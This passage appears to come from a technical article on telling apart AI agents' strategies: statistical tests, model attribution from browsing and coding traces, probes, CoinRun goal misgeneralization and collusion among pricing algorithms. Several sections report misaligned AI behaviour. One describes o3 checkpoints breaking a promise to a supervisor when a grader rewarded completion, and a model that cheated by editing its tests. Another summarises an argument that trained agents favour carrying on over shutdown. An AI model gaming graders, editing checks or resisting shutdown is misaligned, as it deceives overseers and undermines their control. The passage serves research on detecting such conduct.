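If both agents attempted the same tasks, it is better to swap labels only within each task, so that differences between tasks cannot affect the result. With one run per agent on each of six tasks, there are 2⁶ = 64 labellings, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. If the claim is about training recipes, the test has to swap labels between trained models rather than individual runs, so with three models per recipe the p-value cannot fall below 0.10, however many runs each model makes.

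Comparing many agents produces false alarms. Fourteen agents form 91 pairs, and if all of them behaved identically, about five pairs would still have p-values below 0.05. *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* uses the Holm correction, which limits these false alarms by requiring the smallest of the 91 p-values to be below 0.05/91, or about 0.0005. A test with 1,000 shuffles cannot meet that threshold, because the smallest p-value it can produce is about 0.001.

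A low p-value also doesn't mean the difference is large. With enough runs, the p-value will be low even if one agent tests in 20% of its steps and the other in 21%, so the investigator should also report the size of the gap.

### The classifier test

Another way to test for a difference is to train a classifier to tell the agents apart. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the procedure. The investigator labels each run with its agent, splits the runs at random into a training set and a test set, trains the classifier on the first and measures its accuracy on the second. If the two agents behave identically, accuracy should be close to 50%.

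The accuracy a classifier needs to show that two agents differ depends on the number of test runs, *n*. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that chance accuracy varies around 1/2 with a variance of about 1/(4*n*). At the usual 5% level, a classifier needs 15 correct answers out of 20, or 59 out of 100. The same work lists as weaknesses that training uses up some of the runs and that accuracy can change only in steps of 1/*n*. For small samples, a permutation test on a distance is usually the better choice. But a classifier can find a useful combination of features that nobody thought to measure. It may fail because it has too little data or the wrong features, so failure does not show that the agents are the same.

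When agents attempt each task several times, a random split can leak information from the training set into the test set. For example, the classifier may learn that agent X opens a particular file on task 7, then be tested on task 7 again. That difference is real but may not help on other tasks. The problem is worse if the agents attempted different tasks, because the classifier only has to recognise the task. Keeping all runs of a task on the same side of the split solves this. Runs of one task also tend to resemble each other, so 100 test runs on 20 tasks carry less information than the 100 independent runs the formula assumes. Shuffling the labels within tasks and retraining the classifier each time gives a safer p-value.

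Another problem in attribution is that the true agent may not be among the candidates. An ordinary classifier assigns every run to one of the agents in its training data. To allow the result "none of these", the investigator sets a threshold for how well a run must match, then tests it on agents that were not used to train the classifier or set the threshold.

The choice of features can matter as much as the choice of classifier. *AgentTrace* gave six language models awkward strings to copy exactly into a tool call. When a copy was malformed, the tool returned an error and the model tried to fix the copy. A classifier that used only the counts of each kind of repair identified the model in 77% of trials, and one that also used their order did so in 96%. The order was especially useful for two Llama 3 models of different sizes, which split text into tokens the same way and so tended to make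 the same initial errors. The outcome of the first attempt could not separate these two models, but adding the repairs raised accuracy for the pair to 93%. The smaller model often got stuck repeating small corrections, while *AgentTrace* describes the larger one as making more structured repairs.

### How long a recording has to be

*AgentTrace* treats the repairs as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. If the states are types of action, the chain is a table of how often each type follows each of the others. Mathematicians have studied how long a single recording must be to show whether it came from a known chain or a different one.

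For a broad class of chains, Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, prove that a recording of about this many steps is enough:

(1/π\*) × max { √*d* / ε², *t*_mix }

Here *d* is the number of states, and ε is the size of difference to detect, measured at the state where the chains differ most. π\* is the share of time the known chain spends in its rarest state, and *t*_mix is roughly the number of steps before its state barely depends on where it started. The expression leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the number of steps needed grows, not its exact value.

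With ten states and ε = 0.2, √*d*/ε² is about 79. If *t*_mix is smaller than that, the expression comes to about 790 steps when the rarest state takes up 10% of the steps, and 7,900 when it takes up 1%. The larger figure is equal to more than 200 runs as long as the Django repairs. Rarer states require longer recordings because a recording shows what follows a state only when it passes through that state. To see 79 examples of what an agent does after a rare kind of error, an investigator may have to record thousands of steps in which the error does not occur. Wolfer and Kontorovich's procedure first checks whether the recording visits each state about as often as expected, and then tests, state by state, what comes next.

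Sometimes a recording of any length cannot show that two agents differ. *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory* (Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin, 2017) gives an example of two chains with the same seven states. Four of the states connect only to each other, as do the other three. The chains behave differently among the four states but identically among the three, so a recording that starts among the three will never show the difference.

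Other tests need fewer visits to rare states but make stronger assumptions. Daskalakis and colleagues studied symmetric chains, in which moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back. With a different measure of distance, they needed about *n*/ε steps for *n* states, plus a term that depends on how long the chain takes to reach its least accessible state. *Testing Markov Chains Without Hitting* (Cherapanamjeri and Bartlett, 2019) removed that term by testing groups of well-connected states separately, but needed about *n*/ε⁴ steps. *Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains* (Fried and Wolfer, 2021) extended the method to chains that look statistically the same forwards and backwards. Coding agents don't fit either assumption, since they usually search before they edit and never submit first.

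These theorems also assume that one of the two chains is known exactly. An investigator with recordings of two agents knows neither chain, so needs more data. But the investigator can usually start many new runs from different situations, which the theorems do not allow. A practical precaution is to count how often each agent reached each state and draw no conclusion about states that either agent rarely reached. *On the α-lazy version of Markov chains in estimation and testing problems* (2021) discusses a related measure, the expected time until a chain has visited every state at least *k* times, and notes that there is no known way to estimate it directly from one recording.

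### Identifying models that browse the web

Lugoloobi and colleagues' browser study, published in May 2026, is one of the more thorough tests of attribution. Fourteen language models each attempted 1,050 tasks once, in the same harness. The tasks came in four sets, two that required finding answers on Wikipedia and two that required finding products on Amazon. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and page changes, from which the researchers computed 41 features. They trained classifiers on half of the tasks and tested them on a separate quarter.

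The best-identified model, Seed-2.0-Lite, reached an F1 score of 96% on one of the Wikipedia sets. Averaged over all 14 models, the best type of classifier scored between 73% and 79%, depending on the task set, compared with about 7% by chance. Its lowest score for any model was 45%. It needed fairly long sessions. Its average score was 27% after ten recorded events, 72% after 100, and 75% on complete sessions.

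The scores fell sharply when the test runs came from a different setting. The researchers tested harness changes with six of the models and two of the task sets.

| Training runs | Average F1 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| same task set as the test | 73–79% | 7% |
| the other task set on the same website | 41–56% | 7% |
| both task sets on that website | 71–81% | 7% |
| the other website | 26–30% | 7% |
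| same harness as the test | 80–83% | 17% |
| the other harness | 10–21% | 17% |
| both harnesses | 74–81% | 17% |

A classifier trained on runs from one harness was therefore almost useless in the other. Training on runs from both harnesses restored most of the accuracy, but the classifier may have learned two signatures for each model, one per harness, so this doesn't show that a model has a signature independent of its harness.

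Even changing the questions could remove a signature. When the classifier was trained and tested on the same Wikipedia set, Qwen3.5-27B was among the easiest models to identify, with scores of 91% and 97% on the two sets. When it was trained on one set and tested on the other, its score for this model fell below 2%, although the website and the harness were the same. The signature may have depended on the type of question, or on conditions when the runs were recorded, such as how busy the server was.

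Timing was the strongest clue in the main experiment, but not the only one. In a smaller experiment with three models, the researchers trained classifiers on runs served by one piece of software and tested them on runs served by another. Classifiers using only timing features scored 80–85%. Those using features of the actions, such as their types, click positions and scrolling, scored 70–73%, about twice the score expected from guessing.

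How well a model could be identified did not simply reflect how capable it was. The correlation between a model's accuracy on one of the Wikipedia sets and the F1 score for identifying it was only 0.14, which is not significant with 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the questions correctly and was identified with an F1 score of 69%, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B answered 3% correctly and was identified with a score of 90%. However, UI-TARS finished only 10 of the 75 questions within the 40-turn limit, so its unfinished sessions may have helped to identify it.

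Detecting unknown agents worked much less well. The researchers left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier's output separated its runs from those of the other 13. The score is the probability that a random run by the unknown model looks less familiar than a random run by a known one, so 0.5 is chance. Most models scored above 0.6, with GPT-5.4 the highest at 0.84. But Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was among the known models, scored below 0.5 on three of the four task sets. This is probably because a classifier learns only the features that separate the agents in its training data, so an unfamiliar agent can look like a clear example of one of them.

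### Checking which model runs inside a coding harness

A company that pays for one model may want to know whether its provider is secretly serving another. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, built a system called LIDAR to check this from a coding agent's behaviour. It gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

- **Verification.** The agent fixes a function that handles blank text incorrectly. In the second version, the instructions also require it to run the tests.
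- **Recovery.** The agent runs the tests, fixes a bug and confirms that the tests pass. In the second version, the first test command fails with a temporary error.
- **Conflict.** The agent changes a function to match a specification. In the second version, one of the existing tests contradicts the specification.

The six runs count as one sample, so related runs are not treated as independent evidence. LIDAR describes each sample with 272 features. Of these, 144 record what happened in particular versions, such as whether the agent ran a check after its last edit or looked into the cause of an error before retrying. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations over the six runs, for example of how often the agent used each kind of command. No feature uses response times, file paths or the names of models or providers. LIDAR then finds the model whose reference samples are most similar,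 taking into account that many features are correlated.

The researchers tested 24 models from eight families, with 15 reference samples per model in each harness. LIDAR correctly identified the model for 91% of test samples in OpenCode, 99% in OpenHands and 96% in mini-swe-agent, compared with 4% by chance. The best of three earlier methods, which mainly analyse a model's text, scored 77%, 81% and 67%. The researchers had designed the features and settings using the first two harnesses, so the mini-swe-agent result is the best evidence that the method works in a new harness. LIDAR still needs new reference samples for every harness.

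For the test with unknown models, LIDAR had references for 16 models. Four others were used to develop the detector of unknown models, and four more were reserved for the final test. LIDAR correctly identified and accepted 71–76% of samples from the 16 known models, and wrongly accepted 12–15% of samples from the four reserved for the final test. One failed check is weak evidence that a provider has switched models, because about a quarter of the samples from known models also failed. The false acceptance rate is uncertain because it is based on only four models.

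The reference and test samples used the same six tasks. This suits an audit, where the investigator chooses the tasks, but the high accuracy does not show that the models would differ in the same ways on other software problems. Wang and colleagues found that each task contributed to the result. Leaving out the conflict task reduced accuracy the most, by 7 percentage points, although this also left fewer runs to analyse.

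### From an identifiable agent to a different strategy

Correctly matching new runs to the agents that produced them shows that the agents differ in some stable way under the conditions tested, but not that they use different strategies. In the grid example, suppose the only difference that matters is whether a route follows the diagonal, as A and B do, or the edge, as C does. The last two columns give the best possible accuracy for identifying the agent from one run.

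| First agent | Second agent | Using every move | Using only "diagonal or edge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| always A | always B | 100% | 50% |
| always A | always C | 100% | 100% |
| A in 90% of runs, C in 10% | C in 90% of runs, A in 10% | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy in the last column can be high because the agents use different strategies, as in the second row, or because they use the same strategies at different rates, as in the third. To tell these cases apart, the investigator also has to check which strategies each agent ever uses.

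To test whether two agents differ in strategy, the investigator first decides which differences count as surface variation and removes them from the data. For a browsing agent, these might be pauses, total duration and the exact position of clicks. For a coding agent, they might be the choice between equivalent commands, options that only change how output looks, and the wording of messages. The number of steps may also need to be removed if it reflects only how an agent divides up its work. The investigator then trains a new classifier on the remaining data and tests it on new tasks. A new classifier is needed because one that learned to rely on timing will do badly without it, even if the remaining features are enough to tell the agents apart.

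It also helps to train a classifier on the removed features alone. If this classifier identifies the agents almost perfectly, the original result was weak evidence that their strategies differed, although they still might.

Wording is a good example of a feature to remove. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models scored much lower on the factor for words like "we" and "please" (the correlation between score and release date was −0.68). A classifier could therefore use these words to separate old models from new ones without any information about how the models work.

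Neither attribution study carried out the whole test. The action features in the browser study still included click positions. Also in that study, four models received identical step-by-step instructions for finding a product, and a classifier trained on those runs scored 96%, compared with 25% by chance. If the models followed the instructions, the classifier identified them mostly by how they carried out a single procedure.

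LIDAR comes closer because it leaves out response times and many of its features describe real choices. For example, on one version of the verification task, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and finished, Kimi K2.7 read the edited file again, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests. But 58 of the 272 features describe what an agent writes about its plans and results, and the researchers did not report accuracy without them.

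After removing surface features, the investigator can compare what the agents do in the same kind of situation, such as after a failed test. This requires checking that both agents reached that situation. In the recovery task, an agent that never runs the tests never sees the temporary error, so its run gives no evidence of how it would respond to that error.

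## Building situations in which the strategies lead to different actions

If two strategies prescribe the same actions in every situation an agent normally reaches, recording more of its normal runs will never show which one it follows. Suppose an agent always crosses the five-by-five grid by route C (RRRRDDDD). It may have learned to go right until it meets the edge and then down, or it may have memorised eight moves. By Bayes' rule, each run multiplies the odds between these explanations by

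P(run | edge rule) / P(run | memorised moves)

On this grid the two probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1, and even a thousand runs leave the odds unchanged. To change them, the investigator needs a probe, a situation in which the rival strategies lead to different actions. Adding a sixth column on the right creates one. The edge rule now produces RRRRRDDDD, while the memorised moves end one square short of the corner.

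### Goals that fit the same training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the set of goals that an agent's training behaviour leaves open. They treat a goal as a reward function θ, which gives each situation a number. The training-compatible goal set is

G_T = { θ : in every situation visited in training, the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward under θ }

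Some goals in this set differ in ways that never affect behaviour. For example, doubling every reward changes no actions, so no probe could detect it. Other goals lead to the same actions throughout training but different actions elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and shows that it can produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

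The set of goals compatible with an agent's training can be very large, because training may give no information about the rewards of situations the agent never visited. Krakovna and Kramar apply this to an agent that can either shut down or carry on in an unfamiliar situation. If a compatible goal favours shutting down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could keep revisiting produces a goal that fits the training equally well but favours carrying on. If there are *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals that favour one option over the other favour carrying on. When *n* is 9, that is at least 90%.

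Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that training selects a compatible goal at random. Real training favours some goals over others, so 90% is not a forecast for any particular agent. The proof also assumes that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any situation it saw in training.

### Designing a probe

A probe takes five steps:

1. Write down the rival strategies and the actions that each one predicts.
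2. Find a situation in which the predictions differ, and change as little else as possible.
3. Check that the agent is still competent there, because a confused agent can look like one with a different strategy.
4. Run the probe repeatedly.
5. Add a control, a situation that is just as unfamiliar but in which the rivals predict the same actions.

On the grid, a good control adds the sixth column on the left, behind the starting square. The grid is again six squares wide, but both strategies lead to the same moves, RRRRDDDD. If the agent wanders in the control, the unfamiliar width has probably confused it, so its moves in the probe are weak evidence for either strategy.

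Suppose an agent does what its strategy predicts in 90% of runs and what the rival strategy predicts in the other 10%. Each probe run then multiplies the odds by 9 in favor of the strategy that predicted the action, and three independent runs that agree multiply them by 729. An agent that acts without randomness will repeat itself exactly on the same grid, so the investigator should use grids of several sizes. If the agent does something that neither strategy predicts, the list of rivals is incomplete.

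Sometimes a probe arises without intervention, like the seventh choice that separated two rules in the left-or-right example. In other cases the investigator has to create one, as economists do when they make a pricing algorithm cut its price.

### Searching for disagreements automatically

An investigator who has two agents but no theory of how they differ can use a program to search for situations in which they act differently. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) introduces an algorithm for this called DISAGREEMENTS. One agent, the Leader, plays the game, and at every step the program also computes what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do. When the two choose different actions, the program saves the situation and lets the Disagreer play on for a few steps. It then restores the saved situation and the Leader continues. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the Leader's choices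 determine which situations come up.

Many disagreements don't matter. One car may overtake on the left and another on the right, and both end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore ranks disagreements by how far apart the two branches end:

importance = | V(last situation of the Leader) − V(last situation of the Disagreer) |

V is the sum of both agents' estimates of how good a situation is, with each agent's estimates rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The program turns the five most important disagreements into video clips.

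Amitai and Amir tested the clips on 74 people, who picked the better of two agents at Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The three agents averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. Some participants saw clips of the disagreements, while others saw separate clips of each agent's most important decisions. Those who saw the disagreements chose the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs. In a second study, 45 people compared the habits of driving agents, and the advantage was less clear. It was significant for one pair of agents, mostly because the separate clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

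The algorithm needs the agents' value estimates and a simulator that can return to a saved situation. It finds disagreements only in situations that at least one of the agents reaches in its own play. On the five-by-five grid, an agent with the edge rule and an agent with the memorised moves would never disagree.

#### Preference or ability

A disagreement may show only that one agent is worse at the task. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to filter out such cases. They collected disagreements in the same way, but attributed one to preference only if it met three conditions:

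- Both agents are confident in their choice, with an average confidence above 0.8 out of 1.
- They give the situation similar values, within 0.1 of each other.
- After each agent has followed its own route for up to ten steps, the value it gives to its end point is within 0.1 of the value the other agent gives to its own.

The researchers tested the filter on simulated cars that had to merge into a lane with another car in it. A cautious agent slowed down and merged behind the other car. The researchers trained more agents with an increasing reward for progress. They compared each with the cautious agent, with a twin trained on the same reward, and with an agent that had trained too briefly to learn the task. The table shows how many disagreements the filter attributed to preference.

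| Weight on progress | Against the cautious agent | Against the twin | Against the undertrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1,490 | 0 of 2,910 | 0 of 2,691 |
| 2 | 182 of 2,779 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,001 |
| 3 | 216 of 2,464 | 0 of 1,843 | 0 of 2,006 |
| 4 | 927 of 2,756 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

The agent with a weight of 1 also merged behind the other car, so zero was the right count. The other three sped up and merged in front. The filter therefore raised no false alarms, even though twins with the same reward disagreed about single actions thousands of times. But with a weight of 2, it kept only 7% of the disagreements between agents that merged on opposite sides of the other car, so the count is a poor measure of how much two agents differ.

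The conditions also rely on the agents' own estimates, so a poor agent that overrates its results could pass. An investigator who can't see these estimates could use how consistently an agent repeats its choice in place of its confidence, and the score it goes on to earn in place of its estimate of the end point's value.

### CoinRun: moving the coin

The best-known test of a trained agent's goal uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" worked equally well on all of these levels, so adding more levels of the same kind would not have distinguished the two strategies.

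The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. They still got past the enemies and obstacles, so they were still competent. The researchers counted this outcome separately from failures of ability, in which the agent died or got stuck.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline, so the coin probably influenced them somewhat.

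The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents far more likely to go for the coin, and doing it in more levels increased that likelihood further.

Moving the coin did not rule out a third explanation, that the agents had learned to go to the wall, because the coin had always been next to a wall in training. To test this, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. Looking inside the network could have wrongly suggested that the agent was heading for the wall, because the part that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall.

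A similar experiment separated colour from shape. Agents that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went for the gem 89% of the time.

### How rare the revealing situations can be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) generalises the CoinRun result. It compares a true goal, such as reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner where the cheese usually lies. A level is non-distinguishing if every optimal way of pursuing the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some optimal way of pursuing the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount.

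Ordinary training maximises the average return. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the levels is distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average can therefore produce such an agent whenever α is no larger than ε. If 1% of the levels are distinguishing, an agent could fail all of them and still be within 0.01 of the best average.

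The alternative is to train against the worst case. Regret is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest expected regret, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. In the example, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, where the regret could be as high as 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent gets within ε of the best possible result against such an adversary, its average return on any mix of the same levels is within ε of the best possible for that mix.

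In their experiments, ordinary training reliably produced the true goal only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two maze games and 1% in a third game. Regret-based training usually needed fewer. The strongest version, which could modify levels and had access to the best possible return on each, worked well in all three games at every share above zero that the researchers tested, down to one level in 100,000. But when the same method estimated the best return from the agent's past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in a game of collecting keys and opening chests. High returns were rare on that game's distinguishing levels, so the estimates of regret were misleading.

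An investigator comparing finished agents can adapt the idea by searching for levels on which the agents' results differ most. Existing recordings can be searched in the same way. If one run in a thousand distinguishes the strategies, an average over all the runs will hide it, so it is better to look for that run and read it first.

### Teaching a language model opposite beliefs

With language models, the rival strategies may depend on what the model believes. During training, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that does what its users or developers want will act the same as one that does whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking.

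If the prompt simply states that the grader wants one thing and the users another, a model may not believe it, or may recognise it as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code the users preferred. The researchers therefore taught models these preferences by training them further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, using about 4,600 for each preference. The documents described what each party wanted but not how models behave, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

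Teaching one preference at a time gave ambiguous results. Suppose a model learns that the grader favours list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts to use more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite facts:

| | The grader prefers | Users prefer |
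|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | comprehensions | loops |
| Copy 2 | loops | comprehensions |

The measure is the gap between how often the model uses comprehensions in copy 1 and how often it does in copy 2. The model sides with the grader if the gap is positive and with the users if it is negative. A general habit of using comprehensions raises the rate in both copies, so it does not by itself create a gap. On short Python tasks, the gap was 29 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 83 points for a version that had learned to cheat by editing its tests.

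The researchers also checked the method on three models that they had trained to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On the short Python tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this model had learned its role less thoroughly than the others.

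The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks and three choices of style. As a control, the researchers set other parties against each other, such as users against a fictional EU law. The gaps between these parties changed much less across versions, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anything in the documents. On two of the four main sets of tasks, however, the increase in siding with the grader was small or uncertain.

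Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Promise broken when the preferences are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

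Each figure comes from about 300 runs. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, so an evaluator who saw only its 9% might wrongly conclude that it had learned to keep promises.

All four versions of o3 come from a single training run, so other models may develop differently. The method also assumes that the documents change only the intended beliefs. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies removes such effects only if they are equally strong in both. A gap near zero between the copies would be hard to interpret, since models did not always recall the documents while working on a task. Even a large gap doesn't show whether a model sides with the grader because it values approval for its own sake or because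 it seeks approval to protect some other goal.

### Two monkeys with the same score

A difference in strategy can also go unnoticed because nobody has examined the part of the record that would show it. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, studied two monkeys that chose between a target on the left and one on the right. A picture signalled whether to repeat the previous choice or switch. One rectangle and one square meant "stay", and a different rectangle and square meant "shift". A monkey could learn what to do for each picture separately, or group the pictures by rule. Both strategies lead to the same choices, and the two monkeys' accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.93).

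Recordings from the prefrontal cortex, however, showed that while the picture was visible, one monkey's brain activity grouped the pictures mainly by shape and the other's mainly by rule. This led the researchers to reanalyze the reaction times by shape and by rule, and they found small differences they had missed before. The first monkey's reaction times varied significantly with shape but not with rule, and the second's varied with rule but not with shape.

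The reaction times fit the idea of two strategies but don't prove it. The researchers also trained 80 artificial networks on the task and found only a moderate correlation (0.35 to 0.39) between how a network represented the pictures and the pattern of its reaction times. An investigator might get stronger evidence by teaching each monkey a new response to the "stay" rectangle and then showing it the other pictures. A monkey that groups pictures by rule might carry the new response over to the "stay" square, while one that groups them by shape might carry it over to the other rectangle.

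Even agents that match in every probe may differ in a situation that nobody has tried. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes unusually broad tests of agents from over 100 training procedures, each in more than 250 new environments. If two agents acted alike in 250 situations drawn at random from a collection, we could be 95% confident that they differ in at most 1.2% of that collection. This limit does not apply to situations outside the collection. For example, a CoinRun agent that goes right and one that goes for the coin could match on any number of levels with the coin at the end, yet differ on levels where the coin is elsewhere.

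## A worked case: did pricing algorithms learn to punish price cuts?

In 2020, four economists reported that simple pricing algorithms had learned, without being instructed to, to keep prices high and punish a seller that cut its price. Their main evidence came from one kind of probe. Researchers have since repeated the probe, reversed it and added controls, but they still disagree about what it shows.

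### The market and the original probe

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two sellers of similar products. In each period, both set their prices at the same time. The cheaper one sells more, but the other still makes some sales. Each unit costs 1 to make. At the competitive price of 1.473, neither seller can earn more in the current period by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.925.

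When both sellers charge 1.925, each earns about 0.34 per period, compared with 0.22 at the competitive price. If one seller cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.925, the seller that cuts earns 0.41 and the other earns only 0.20. Cutting the price is therefore profitable unless it leads to losses later.

Each seller is a Q-learning agent, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each state and updates an estimate whenever it tries that price in that state. It often tries random prices at first, then does so less often until it always picks the price with the highest estimate. The state is the pair of prices the two sellers set in the previous period, so with 15 possible prices there are 225 states.

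The collusion index measures how high the final prices are:

index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The scale is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues used the same scale for profits, and their agents scored between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the settings.

High prices alone don't show that the agents learned to retaliate. An agent might keep its price high whatever its rival does, because it stopped experimenting before it discovered that a cut would raise its profit. Calvano and colleagues noted that in an earlier study, Q-learning agents had restricted their output, which raises prices, even when they valued only current profit and had no memory, so they could not have been punishing rivals for past behaviour.

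The two explanations predict the same prices as long as neither seller departs from its learned strategy, so Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single period and then traced both sellers' prices. Economists call the resulting price paths an impulse response. The other seller cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. The researchers interpreted this as a short punishment followed by renewed cooperation.

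### Repeating the probe and reversing it

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market and tested them with learning switched off. The average index was 0.668. The original pattern reappeared, so it does not depend on one group's code. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, from 1.775 to about 1.47 on average. Prices returned to their earlier level or cycle in 1,006 pairs.

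The researchers then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. This helps the other seller, which gains customers. Yet in 960 pairs the other seller cut its price to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as before. This rules out a strategy that retaliates only against cuts.

It does not rule out punishment, because a valid punishment rule may react to any departure from the agreed price. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical study of Q-learning sellers, gives conditions under which they learn such a rule, called the grim trigger. In its version, sellers return permanently to the competitive price after any departure, whether a price rise or a cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept this point and rely on further tests.

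### Would prices have recovered anyway?

With learning and random exploration switched off, each state leads to only one next state. Because there are only 225 states, prices must eventually become constant or enter a repeating cycle. Either outcome is called an attractor. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced the prices from every state. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 states led to the same attractor. Prices in these pairs would return to that attractor after any forced change, whatever its direction or cause.

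As a control, the researchers ran the same probe on agents whose tables contained random numbers. Prices returned exactly to their earlier level in 70.4% of these trials, compared with 99.2% for trained agents. A recovery is weak evidence of a learned strategy, since it often happens without any learning. Prices did recover more reliably and faster with trained agents, taking about 5 periods on average instead of 14.

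But a single attractor is compatible with real punishment. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 if their prices were equal in the last period, and 1.473 otherwise. From any starting prices, they reach 1.925 within two periods, so there is only one attractor. A forced price rise triggers the same response as a cut. Yet the rule deters cuts, because cutting to 1.66 gains 0.07 immediately but loses 0.11 in the next period, and longer series of cuts do no better. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a Q-learning algorithm that converged to a rule with this kind of one-period punishment.

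Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same structure. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) maps the responses of trained Q-learning sellers and also finds a single steady state. Because prices usually fall before returning to that state, the study concludes that the sellers learned to reward and punish.

### Changing the partner

If each agent had learned a general strategy for keeping prices high, that strategy should still work with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs, again with learning off. Across 2,000 pairings, the average index was 0.134, down from 0.669. Whatever kept prices high depended on the two agents having trained together.

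Different target prices cannot be the main explanation, though they could lead each new partner to treat the other's normal price as a deviation. The index was still only 0.138 when the researchers matched agents whose original pairs had converged to the same price.

Agents can also pass this test without punishing anyone. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which agents kept prices high across different settings, even though they could see only their own last price and so could not respond to a rival's cut.

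Another test used a scripted partner that started at a cooperative price and followed a grim trigger strategy. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents undercut it and set off permanent punishment. Most agents were therefore not deterred by an unfamiliar punisher, but the test doesn't show whether they would punish a rival themselves or what they would do if they could learn from the experience.

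The researchers also wrote punishment rules by hand and stored them in tables of the same size. These rules worked, so if the agents failed to learn such rules, it was not for lack of memory.

### Which deviations pay

Punishment deters a cut only if the later losses outweigh the immediate gain. For the one-period cut, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an average gain of 0.035 and later losses of 0.208, with each period's profit weighted at 95% of the previous one's. The cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%). Their results support the original study on this point.

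A seller could also cut its price repeatedly, or time its cuts to exploit the other's response. If the partner's policy is fixed, the value *V* of the best plan from state *s* satisfies

*V*(*s*) = max over *p* of { π(*p*, σ(*s*)) + 0.95 *V*(*p*, σ(*s*)) }

Here *p* is the seller's price, σ(*s*) is the partner's price in state *s*, and π is the seller's profit. The two prices form the next state. A computer can solve this exactly for 225 states.

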